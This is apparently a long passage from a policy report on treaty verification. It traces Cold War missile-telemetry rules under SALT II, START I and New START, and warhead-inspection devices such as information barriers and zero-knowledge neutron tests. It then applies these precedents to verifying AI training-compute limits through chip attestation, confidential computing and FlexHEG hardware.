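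The word "impedes" caused the most trouble, because whether encryption impedes verification depends on what else the verifier can observe. To prove a breach, the United States would have had to show that it could not get the same information another way. For example, Robinson's official claimed that the United States had a secret method of determining missile accuracy without telemetry. If a Soviet delegate had asked whether encrypted accuracy data were a problem, a truthful "no" would have hinted at that method. Without such a method, the truthful answer would have been "yes", which would have revealed a gap that Soviet engineers could exploit.

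Robinson also quoted Daniel Graham, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency and a critic of SALT II, who said the Soviets had not known that a certain American satellite took pictures until they obtained its manual. Such secrets are valuable because states take less trouble to hide things from a sensor they don't know about.

### The SS-25 and the question Washington would not answer

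This difficulty surfaced openly in the quarrel over the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union was testing in the early 1980s. The Washington Times obtained details of a secret American report from 1984 on Soviet violations. American diplomats had complained about the coding in the joint commission in Geneva, according to Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*. A Soviet commissioner denied that the test had concealed data. He added that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with SALT II, since the United States had never ratified it. (Both governments had nonetheless said they would not undercut the treaty.)

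The Soviet side then asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up. Washington refused, because the answer would have shown the limits of its electronic collectors. The request seemed fair, since a state told to stop impeding verification needs to know what to change, but a state that wanted to hide more would make the same request. Part of the answer became public anyway when Gertz quoted the secret report as saying that the United States had no alternative source of data normally available for the SS-25 and two other new missiles.

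The only figure for the extent of the encryption comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Its paper *Violating SALT* (1984), which argued for tests of an American anti-satellite weapon, asserted that the Soviets encrypted more than 90 per cent of the SS-25's test data. It gave no source for the percentage. Even if the figure was right, it would not have proved a breach of SALT II, because the few readable channels might have included acceleration and fuel flow.

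Heritage's more serious charge was that Moscow encrypted the telemetry to hide a violation of SALT II. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and Heritage believed that the SS-25 was Moscow's second. To test that claim, Washington needed to know the missile's characteristics, which unencrypted telemetry would have helped to reveal. President Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the SS-25 and the encryption of test data among his reasons.

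### START I names the data

Negotiators of the next treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), had to decide whether the text should specify what each side needed from the other's telemetry. In November 1990 White House staff asked the intelligence agencies which features of Soviet telemetry signals they would want specified. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, supplied some but advised against relying on them. It preferred a promise that each side's practices would remain "sufficient" for the other to monitor the treaty, meaning no worse than current practice in transmitted power and signal type. The NRO's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) called the data collected under those practices adequate but not robust, and recommended exchanging tapes as a supplement. An Admiral Studemann had argued for negotiating detailed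 parameters at the outset.

The government released the memo in 2019 with the parameters still blacked out. That fits the earlier refusal in Geneva, since a state that discloses the weakest signal it can use also reveals how sensitive its receiver is.

START I, signed in July 1991, went much further than "sufficient". Its rules covered each test flight from preparation to analysis. They appear in the State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), which includes later amendments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which reproduces the American government's commentary, explains the reasons for many of the rules.

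A state that planned to use a new kind of tape or recorder had to demonstrate it to the other side at least 30 days before the flight. The other side could then buy the playback equipment and obtain training and spare parts. Russia supplied units that the NSA used to process Russian tapes, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

During the flight, the testing state had to broadcast nearly everything the missile measured, although the treaty did not require it to take any particular measurement. It could never encrypt data about how the stages or the bus were working, which revealed throw-weight and the number of releases.

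Within 65 days (50 in the original text), the testing state sent the receiving state tapes of the whole broadcast. It included a summary that gave the times of any gaps or poor recordings and, where possible, explained them. If a tape seemed incomplete or unreadable, the receiving state could complain, and the testing state then had to provide an explanation or a new copy.

The state also sent what the protocol calls interpretive data, in two layers. The first described the format of the broadcast, apart from signals originating in a re-entry vehicle: the number of bits in a word and words in a frame, the position of each measurement in the frame, and how the equipment had compressed or encoded it. This let the other side turn the stream of bits into columns of numbers. The second layer gave the names of measurements and the factors for converting the numbers into physical values. States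 had to provide this only for data needed to determine the acceleration of the stages and the bus, the times at which they separated, and the times of the commands and releases for re-entry vehicles. For every other column, they could give just a designator, so the recipient might see all the readings of a sensor without being told whether it measured temperature or pressure.

Finally, the testing state calculated an acceleration profile of the entire missile, with values at least five times a second and, if the measurements allowed it, a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. A state that had taken no suitable measurements still had to supply a profile based on engineering estimates, so it could not avoid the requirement by leaving out an instrument. The separate release times were useful because a profile of that precision could miss a release. If a bus accelerating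 at only 0.5 metres per second squared dropped a tenth of its mass, its acceleration would rise by less than 0.06 metres per second squared.

The exceptions mostly protected re-entry vehicles. As one falls back through the atmosphere, hot, electrically charged gas surrounds it and blocks its radio, so the protocol let states record re-entry measurements on board. They had to provide a copy only if they recovered the tape. The American Minuteman II could record its re-entry data on board throughout the flight, because redesigning such an old missile would have been expensive. Each side could also encrypt some data during tests of retired missile types, and during two tests a year of one existing type. In these tests, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the bus or, on a missile without one, from the last stage. A state could not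 switch to another existing type until it had retired the one it had chosen.

These rules also let the verifier check the tapes. American antennas could record much of the broadcast contained on the Russian tapes, so comparing the two might have exposed a doctored tape. For measurements recorded on board, the protocol required the re-entry vehicle to broadcast before and after the radio blackout where possible, and to repeat some of the recorded data afterwards. According to the American commentary, these broadcasts helped the monitoring side verify that the tapes were authentic.

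START I required the parties to disclose far more than the minimum, since the tapes held every broadcast measurement and not only the three kinds they had agreed to explain. In exchange, they got a clear test for breaches. A state broke the rule if it failed to send a tape or encrypted the data from a stage, and the other side did not have to prove that its own sensors had missed anything.

### New START needs less telemetry

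The two countries exchanged telemetry on every flight until START I expired in December 2009. Under that treaty, they needed it to assess throw-weight, warhead releases and acceleration. New START, signed the following year, did not limit throw-weight or the development of new missile types, and according to the State Department fact sheet, verifying its limits did not require telemetry. *Land and Sea Exchange*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists those limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in all. Inspectors could check such counts on the ground while the inspections lasted.

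The parties kept a small telemetry exchange to promote openness. Each year their joint commission agreed on an equal number of launches, up to five, and each state chose which of its own launches to share. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the US Defense Department, required a state to announce before a launch that it might share the data, and to specify the frequencies. The state could not encrypt data it might hand over from those launches, but it could deny access to data from all others by any method. The exchange excluded data from re-entry vehicles.

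In practice, the two sides exchanged data on few launches. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet hostile to the treaty, reported that they would exchange data on one launch each from 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same number for 2012. The Daily Signal complained that the negotiators had reduced telemetry from a means of verification to a gesture of transparency. That description was accurate, and the American government had said much the same, but it doesn't count against the treaty's verification because none of the limits depended on the data. The stronger criticism is that a state could leave every test of its newest missile out of the exchange. This would have badly undermined verification under START I, but it broke no limit in New START.

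### Applying the precedent to AI chips

The clearest lesson for an AI treaty is to specify the quantities that must be reported. Suppose the treaty in the running example merely forbade laboratories to hide records "whenever this impedes verification". A host could encrypt its job register and claim that chip counts were enough. The verifier might know they were not, because an informant had described a false entry or because it could measure a site's electricity use from outside. It would then have to either expose its source or leave the claim unchallenged. A treaty that required a sealed job register and a monthly verdict for every declared cluster would spare the verifier that choice, because a missing report would itself be a breach.

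A list still reveals something, since the other state can infer from each item what the verifier cannot find out alone. This inference is weaker if both states owe the same items and ask for a few that they could obtain without help. Lists also go out of date. START I let a joint commission make technical changes without amending the treaty, and the 2002 text of the telemetry protocol cites commission agreements numbered as high as 48. AI hardware changes faster than missiles did, so a similar commission for AI would have to make changes often.

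The parties would also have to explain how to interpret their data. A register showing that a cluster used 40 million chip-hours proves little unless both sides know whether the figure includes reserved but idle chips, failed jobs and restarts. START I addressed this problem before it entered into force by requiring each side to provide sample data from one of its modern missiles within 120 days of signature. AI powers could do the same with the logs of a small, unimportant training run. If a device computes the verdict, its designers on both sides need the format and the counting rules, but the verifier's analysts never need to see the real logs.

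That last condition marks a difference from START I, under which the parties could hand over raw recordings because a missile separates into parts in flight. Negotiators could open the data on the stages and the bus while protecting much of what happened inside the re-entry vehicle. The logs of a training run can't be divided this way, because the same entries that support the total also contain the secrets. The State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* sets out how START I barred the recipient from publishing telemetry, but such a ban does not solve the copy problem, since the receiving government can still use the data itself.

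New START suggests that negotiators could also reduce disclosure by choosing limits that are easier to check, such as a cap on the number of AI chips. Such a cap would control less, however, because even thirty thousand H100s, a modest number for a whole country, are enough for a threshold run.

The telemetry precedent applies least well to the source of the data. Missile engineers broadcast telemetry because they needed it themselves, and the signal travelled far enough for a rival to record its own copy. With that copy, the rival could notice encryption at once and check the tapes it was later given. AI chips send their records over cables to other machines in the same building. The equivalent of encapsulation, which START I allowed only in special cases, is therefore normal in a data centre. A host could keep every promise about file formats and deadlines and still deliver a false log,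 and the verifier would have no broadcast to compare it with. To get an independent record, the verifier would need an instrument at the cluster that the host also trusted.

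## Warhead inspection devices that show only pass or fail

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked since the late 1980s on inspection instruments that both sides could trust, although the treaties in force did not require them. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) reports that American and Russian arsenals shrank from more than 60,000 warheads during the Cold War to about 16,000 by 2013, but that inspectors counted submarines and missile silos and never checked what the warheads contained. Under a treaty that limited stored warheads or required states to dismantle them, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, because a state could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons.

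Radiation is the obvious evidence for inspectors to check. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, and a good detector outside the container can show which material is inside, how much there is and roughly how it is arranged. Nuclear states keep these facts secret, and revealing them to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

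### One measurement through an information barrier

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and releases only the kind of result the parties agreed on beforehand. MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, described a design from around 2000. Radiation detectors and computers sit inside a shielded enclosure. The operator's controls, the power supply and the indicator lights are outside, and every line into or out of the enclosure has a filter that passes only unclassified signals.

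Suppose the parties agree that a genuine item contains more than two kilograms of plutonium, of which less than 10 per cent is the isotope plutonium-240. (The 10 per cent limit comes from a specification that PNNL, an American government laboratory, wrote for a Russian store of weapons material at Mayak; the two-kilogram limit is illustrative.) The host's staff place the sealed container in front of the detectors. A germanium crystal records the energy of each gamma ray, and because each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, the computer can identify plutonium and calculate that 6 per cent of it is plutonium-240. A neutron counter registers neutrons that arrive almost together, which come mostly from plutonium-240 nuclei splitting spontaneously. From these the computer estimates that the container holds 180 grams of that isotope. Dividing 180 by 0.06 gives a total of 3,000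 grams of plutonium.

The computer then compares these results with the agreed limits and switches on three green lights. The inspector learns that the item passed, but never sees the 6 per cent or the 3,000 grams.

MacArthur wanted the system to hold as little classified data as possible and to protect it with several simple layers, so that no single failure could release a secret. He also proposed two modes of operation. When the device measures unclassified plutonium, screens show everything that happens inside, so the inspectors can check that it works. When it measures a classified item, the operator turns the screens off and leaves only the lights on. The check reassures the inspectors only if the computers work identically in both modes, since a rigged device could measure correctly with the screens on and falsify results with them off.

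### Attributes and templates

The three tests in the example check attributes, which are general properties that the parties have agreed a warhead should have. A device can instead record the radiation pattern of a warhead known to be genuine and compare each new item with this template.

Once the parties have set the limits for each attribute, the host knows exactly which deceptions will succeed, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In the example, the host could remove 900 grams of plutonium and still get three green lights. A template could expose the missing material and distinguish one type of warhead from another. But someone has to store the template, which is itself a secret, and the inspector has to be sure that the reference warhead is real. Governments have mostly preferred attributes, partly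 because a device that checks them doesn't need a classified object for comparison.

### Who handled the device last

The host and the inspector must both trust the inspection device. Certification is the host's assurance that the device leaks nothing, and authentication is the inspector's assurance that it reports truthfully. Either is fairly easy to achieve alone, by letting the side that needs the assurance build and keep the device. But if the inspector controls it, the host fears a hidden transmitter, and if the host controls it, the inspector fears a hidden switch that makes it show a pass. A thorough examination reassures one side only until the other next handles the device.

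The host usually handles the inspection device last, because the device has to enter a weapons site. Once it has measured a real warhead, the host has good reason not to let it leave, since it may still hold the data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, consider a system viable if a host allows it to measure classified items and an inspector, who may need access to the equipment afterwards, has high confidence in the result. They found that no system had met both conditions in thirty years of research. Karpius and Williams (1999), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, partly blamed designers, most of whom had treated authentication as an afterthought.

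One remedy is random selection. Suppose the host delivers ten identical units, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a nine-in-ten chance that she will dismantle it. If the host has rigged two or more, she is certain to dismantle at least one. The host loses no secrets, because none of the nine units has been near a warhead. But the method works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged unit when she takes it apart, which is difficult with a modern processor.

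Kütt and Glaser built a template device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Its designers in the 1970s are very unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat such an inspection device, because nobody had yet imagined one.

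The device counts 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them by energy into twelve broad bands. For each band, the program squares the difference between the measured count and the template's count, then divides by the template's count. It adds up the twelve results, and a sum below 100 is a pass. Kütt and Glaser chose this limit arbitrarily. They took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium nearby, and the two sets of sums were clearly distinct. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for one person to read in full.

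The test did not involve plutonium. The computer also needed two new circuit boards with more recent components, in which someone could hide a switch. A determined state could also counterfeit a 6502 processor. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for counterfeits by examining chips under an X-ray microscope and comparing them with the known circuit.

### What governments built

Governments have put more effort into joint development. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the project was meant to let the two countries place classified weapons material under IAEA monitoring irreversibly and for an indefinite period. The experts settled on a device called AVNG, which checked the three attributes in the example above. *Results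 and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes this method as one of the project's most important results.

American researchers also built a more ambitious system and demonstrated it to Russia in August 2000. It measured six attributes, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them, so anyone authenticating the system had to examine all five.

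The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. Shea recalls that the IAEA's governing board was looking forward to the work, but elections brought new leaders to power in the United States and Russia, and the new administrations declared the project a success and abandoned it. Scientists demonstrated an AVNG prototype in 2009, but by then no agreement remained under which it could be used.

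Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on a single design, and each country built a prototype. The designers used standard electronic parts in separate modules, so that an inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then take the original away to examine. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, where a host would be most likely to hide a fraud.

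Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe testing the device in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid spreading nuclear secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the information barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the declared material. Both teams were highly confident at the end that they had met their obligations, although their report acknowledged obvious weaknesses.

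Some of those weaknesses were serious. The host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The teams only pretended to certify and authenticate the equipment, so the exercise did not test the hardest problem. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

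The exercise also exposed what the two countries called the initialisation problem. A green light meant that the container held the declared radioactive material, but nothing proved that the object was an Odin bomb. Paperwork on the bomb's history helped a little, but the host had written it.

In December 2010 the British hosted another exercise at their Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norwegian inspectors. For security reasons, the hosts would not say how they had built the warhead container. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the radiation measurement would work or how the hosts might make it give a false result, and they left without a suitable plan for inspecting the container.

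The team improved the device and tested it in Scotland in 2012 on real plutonium samples of several hundred grams, checking whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded a threshold. They wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in instructions close to the processor's own, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. But *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still called the result a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field. The 2010 report had already noted that the device became more complex with each added function. Across the whole approach, a more convincing test usually needs a more complicated device, which is harder to trust.

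No treaty has yet required such a device. Political leaders ended the Trilateral Initiative before it could become a treaty, and later governments had no fully trusted instrument ready. In the *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), participants concluded that tough challenges remained but that information barriers and inspection procedures offered a way forward.

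### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier has to protect data that the detectors have already collected. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a comparison in which no instrument records the secret. The host fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the warhead. But before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons. These earlier counts, or preloads, form a negative of that image, so a genuine warhead brings each detector's final count to an agreed total.

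Here is a small example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's preload | 700 | 450 | 200 |
| Count added through the genuine warhead | 300 | 550 | 800 |
| **Total for the genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Count added through a fake | 300 | 700 | 800 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,150** | **1,000** |

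The inspector sees only the totals. She knew in advance that a genuine warhead would give 1,000 at every detector, so she learns nothing about its design from that result. The fake gives 150 more than that at detector B. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, the square root of 1,000, so an excess of 150 is unlikely to be chance.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal the design either. If the preloads were exact numbers, only the count of neutrons that came through the warhead would vary, by about 17 at detector A (the square root of 300) and 28 at detector C. After many inspections, the inspector could work out the design from these differences. The host therefore creates the preloads with a neutron beam, so that they vary randomly too. The totals then vary by about 32 at every detector, whatever the object looks like.

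A dishonest host could try to match the fake with a preload of 700, 300 and 200. To prevent this, the host must supply two preloaded sets, one for a reference warhead that the inspector trusts and one for the item under inspection. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. If one set matches the genuine warhead and the other the fake, she has an even chance of swapping them, which would produce totals of 850 and 1,150 at detector B. If both sets match the same object, the other object's totals will be wrong. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five; a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection in all five.

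An inspector might secretly read the preloads from electronic detectors, and a host might alter the counts, so Glaser, Barak and Goldston turned to tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and both sides can count the bubbles in a photograph.

### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood stood in for the warhead. They placed seven bubble detectors behind it, about 110 centimetres from a source of high-energy neutrons, and added up the results of ten runs. With no object in the way, each detector would have accumulated 1,191 bubbles. The team preloaded the detectors for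 the reference pattern, then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones.

| Pattern under the hood | Chance that a genuine item would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added or removed | 3 in 10^16 or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern produced only ordinary noise, and three of the alterations were unmistakable. The aluminium replacement was harder to distinguish from noise. If inspectors rejected every item that deviated this much, they would wrongly reject about one genuine warhead in 77, so Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such deviations.

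They also calculated an upper limit on the host's chance of cheating successfully when several items are inspected together. The limit is 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of objects, including the reference, and β is the probability that a mismatch between object and preload goes undetected. For ten objects and β = 0.1, the limit is 19 per cent. A second independent round would reduce it to less than 4 per cent.

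The experiment demonstrated the principle under easy conditions, with one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no plutonium or uranium. The inspector would also need a genuine warhead as a reference. Philippe and colleagues suggest that she could choose one from a missile in active service, because a dummy there would be of no use to its owner.

The method also protects the secret only if the preload is correct. Any total that differs from the agreed one reveals something about the object. This helps deter cheating, but an honest host that prepares a preload badly also reveals part of a real design. In the experiment, a simplification in calculating the preloads caused errors of less than 2 per cent. Noise would hide an error that small in a single comparison, but not in the average of hundreds of comparisons.

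### How AI workloads differ from warheads

A warhead inspection starts with a physical signal that the host can't easily imitate. The host may shield the plutonium or add another source, but it can't make lead emit plutonium's gamma rays. An AI workload is software whose logs the host can forge, so an information barrier would have to collect evidence from the running machines before the host could edit it.

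Templates are also harder to apply to training runs than to warheads. Warheads of one type stay nearly identical for years, so a template with some tolerance for noise works. A laboratory may revise its training code every day, and comparing hashes would not show whether a change was a harmless correction or a different project. Templates would suit finished models, which a laboratory can keep unchanged while it sells access to them. For training runs, a treaty would have to use attributes, such as a total below 10^26 operations, even though the host would then know the exact limit.

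Models can be copied perfectly, which has advantages for the verifier. Inspectors can't take a warhead apart without disrupting its owner's plans, but a host could place a copy of a model in a sealed test environment while the original stays in use. The verifier could also have the test repeated on another copy. Cryptographers can even prove some facts about a computation without a measuring device. But a check on one copy of a model doesn't show how many others exist, whereas seals and cameras can keep a warhead in one place. A leak would also do more damage, because stolen weights are ready to use, while a spy who obtained an image of a warhead would still need plutonium and a weapons factory to build one.

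Random selection should work well for AI chips because manufacturers make many identical units. A verifier could pull some from a cluster and cut them open, but might still miss a well-hidden alteration.

Very simple processors would help less in verifying AI treaties than in inspecting warheads. The Apple IIe device could record at most 20,000 gamma rays a second, while thirty thousand H100s at the working speed assumed earlier perform about 10^19 operations a second. The Apple IIe's 6502 processor could easily add up a month of declared totals and compare the sum with the treaty's limit. But much more complicated hardware would have to produce those totals, and the verifier would have to trust that hardware too.

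## Computing the verdict inside the AI chip

Each AI chip could count its own operations and sign the count, and a short program on one of the chips would then add up the counts and compare the sum with the treaty's limit. The two main designs would reach a verdict by similar steps. Confidential computing, which leading AI chips already contain, shields a program and its data from the machine's owner. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal to seal AI chips in an enclosure with a separate processor that monitors everything going in and out.

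### From switching on to the verdict

Suppose a host trains a model on 50,000 H100s, and each chip performs 2.1 × 10^21 operations. At the working speed assumed earlier, this takes about 61 days.

The process starts with secure boot. When a chip switches on, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the maker's signature on the next layer of software and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. Each layer also hashes the next before handing over control. These hashes, called measurements, record which software started.

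A measurement shows that a chip is running some fixed program, but not what that program does. The two governments therefore need a rule program whose source code both can read, and a build process that always turns the same source into exactly the same file. Each government can then build the program itself and calculate the expected hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that one honest party can expose a substituted program by publishing a different hash. It also warns that a correct hash proves nothing about the running code if an administrator can log in afterwards and change it, so the agreed software must have remote login disabled.

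The next step is to measure the workload. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes about 2mkn operations, or 1.1 × 10^12 if all three sizes are 8,192. An H100 at its working speed completes about 360 multiplications of that size a second. A counter that read the sizes from each instruction would therefore have to do only a few hundred additions a second, which even a simple processor can do easily.

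The host could defeat such a counter by writing instructions that hide a multiplication inside something else. The H100 has built-in performance counters that track operations more directly. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers them weak against a cheat because they were made for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Baker and colleagues list the underlying problem as unsolved. Even with trustworthy system software, nobody has shown how to verify what a workload's code does and where its model and data are when the host is trying to disguise them.

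If the measurement can be trusted, the chip signs a workload certificate at the end of each job. The certificate might contain the chip's identity, the hash of its software, the start and end times, hashes of the weights before and after, and the count of 2.1 × 10^21. The times are useful only if the host can't reset the clock, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a reliable clock among its requirements.

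The rule program uses attestation to establish that the certificates come from genuine chips running the agreed software. It sends each chip a new random number, and the chip includes that number in a signed report of its measurements, so the host can't replay an old report. The chip also creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public one in the report. The rule program encrypts its messages with that key, so only the software described in the report can decrypt them. Finally, the rule program checks the chip's signature against a certificate from the chip's maker. The verifier checks the rule program in the same way.

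The program then multiplies 50,000 by 2.1 × 10^21, compares the result, 1.05 × 10^26, with the limit of 10^26, and releases a signed message reading "above the limit". The verifier learns neither the number of chips nor the total, since a total of 9 × 10^26 would have produced the same message. The message matches the host's declaration if the host had declared a threshold run, and otherwise reveals a breach.

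### Deciding which work belongs to one run

The verdict is reliable only if the right certificates are included. If the host leaves out those from 2,400 of its 50,000 chips, the sum falls to 9.996 × 10^25, and the program reports that the run was below the limit.

Recording which chips work together could expose the omission. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the connections between chips to verify how a cluster is configured. If each chip exchanged data only with chips whose identity it had checked, and listed those partners in its certificate, the rule program could start with one chip and follow the lists to find all the others. The missing 2,400 chips would appear as partners without certificates.

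That method doesn't connect work done at different times. A host could train on 30,000 chips, save the weights, and resume a month later on 20,000 chips in another building. The two jobs would take 6.3 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25 operations. Each is below the limit, and the two groups of chips have never exchanged data, but together the jobs make up the same 1.05 × 10^26 run.

The program can use the weights to link two jobs. If the hash of the weights at the start of the second job matches the hash at the end of the first, the program can add the two counts. But the host can break the match by changing a single weight very slightly between jobs. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed account of FlexHEG, proposes a measure that could close this gap. Weights would leave a chip only in encrypted form, and only other FlexHEG devices could decrypt them. Any change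 would then have to take place on a protected chip, which would issue a certificate for it.

A stricter alternative is to assume that weights of unknown origin have already used up the whole limit. This would catch a host that trained them on a hidden cluster, but also a small company that downloaded a public model to adapt it. The parties could keep a list of exempt public models, identified by their hashes.

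The program must also avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and two teams each fine-tune a copy with another 1.5 × 10^25. Each fine-tuned model has a total of 9.5 × 10^25, which is permitted. If the laboratory then averages the two sets of weights into one model, the correct total is 1.1 × 10^26, because the base model counts once. Adding the two models' totals would give 1.9 × 10^26. The program therefore needs a record of which earlier models each model was made from.

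Ansari lists four ways around a compute threshold, taken from earlier research. A family tree of weights deals with two of them: fine-tuning a finished model, and enlarging a small model after training it. It doesn't help when one model learns from another's answers, because no weights pass between them, or when a model is given extra computation during use, which can improve its answers without any training. Defining a run by its fast connections also has a weakness, because Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

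The parties could avoid tracing connections by treating everything a cluster does in a given period as one run. But a laboratory that used its 50,000 chips for five unrelated experiments of 2.1 × 10^25 operations each would then be reported as above the limit, and would have to disclose more about its work to clear itself. A more lenient rule would reduce this risk but let the host split a run to stay under the limit. The parties would have to settle this trade-off in the program's text before any chip could attest to the program.

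### Confidential computing and FlexHEG compared

In confidential computing, the chip encrypts everything the protected program keeps in ordinary memory, using a key that it creates at start-up and destroys when the program stops. FlexHEG uses a separate guarantee processor, which sits on every line between the AI chip and the outside world.

| | Confidential computing | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The protected program; the machine's owner sees only encrypted memory | The guarantee processor sees all traffic; outsiders see only what it releases |
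| Who holds the signing keys | Each chip holds its own, and the maker vouches for them | Each device would hold its own; the treaty parties would hold the keys that approve new rules |
| Who can change the rule | Whoever installs the program, but the other side sees a new hash and can reject it | An agreed number of parties acting together |
| What happens on failure or tampering | Attestation should fail, but the chip can still work without protection | The device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip |

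The weak point of confidential computing in a treaty is the chip maker. According to Trask and colleagues, the protected area, or enclave, is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. A hospital that rents computers can reasonably assume they won't, but a treaty verifier in Beijing can't assume this about an American host using American chips, since Washington could order both companies to cooperate. The innermost firmware is also closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues find some comfort in this layer being identical for every customer and impossible to alter to target one of them, but that doesn't help against a government willing to have the same weakness in every chip it uses.

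The protection is also optional. Nvidia's tests compare the same server with confidential computing on and off, and a host could train with it off. This would produce no certificates, and the verifier would have to notice that expected certificates were missing by checking against an inventory of chips.

FlexHEG addresses both problems. Its designers want the guarantee processor to be open-source so that either side can study the design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips, much as a warhead inspector would take home nine of ten measuring devices to check them. Petrie and colleagues also want all parties to monitor the factories, which is sensible because a dishonest manufacturer could copy the devices' keys before shipping them.

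A host could not simply switch FlexHEG off, because it would share an enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. If someone broke in, the device would erase its secrets and blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip. The later *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also allows one guarantee processor to manage several chips in a single enclosure.

The design protects the host's secrets mainly by keeping information local. The device never contacts a regulator without the owner's permission and review. The owner can build updates from public source code. Petrie and colleagues think the chips could even work in a building with no outside network connection, which would appeal to a military host.

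But nobody has built a FlexHEG fit for a treaty. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described a prototype then being built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, and said it wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version would work, but unsure whether it could be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that no published work has settled how much performance the chip would lose by sending all its traffic through that processor. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

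Ansari also discusses spreading the security across the AI chip itself. A design by Petrie would put 10,000 small blocks on an H100, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to stop an essential part of the chip. Together, the blocks would take up less than one per cent of the chip. An attacker would have to disable thousands of them, but they would lie across the chip's surface with no enclosure to protect them.

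A treaty may not need protection against every attack. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors apply, that tampering should leave evidence. For AI chips, the evidence would have to appear quickly, because a host that breaks open its enclosures at the start of a two-month training run could have the finished model before an annual inspection.

### Testing a model whose weights stay hidden

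If a treaty limited what models can do, the verifier would need test results as well as operation counts. The host's weights are secret, and so are the evaluator's questions, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to answer them.

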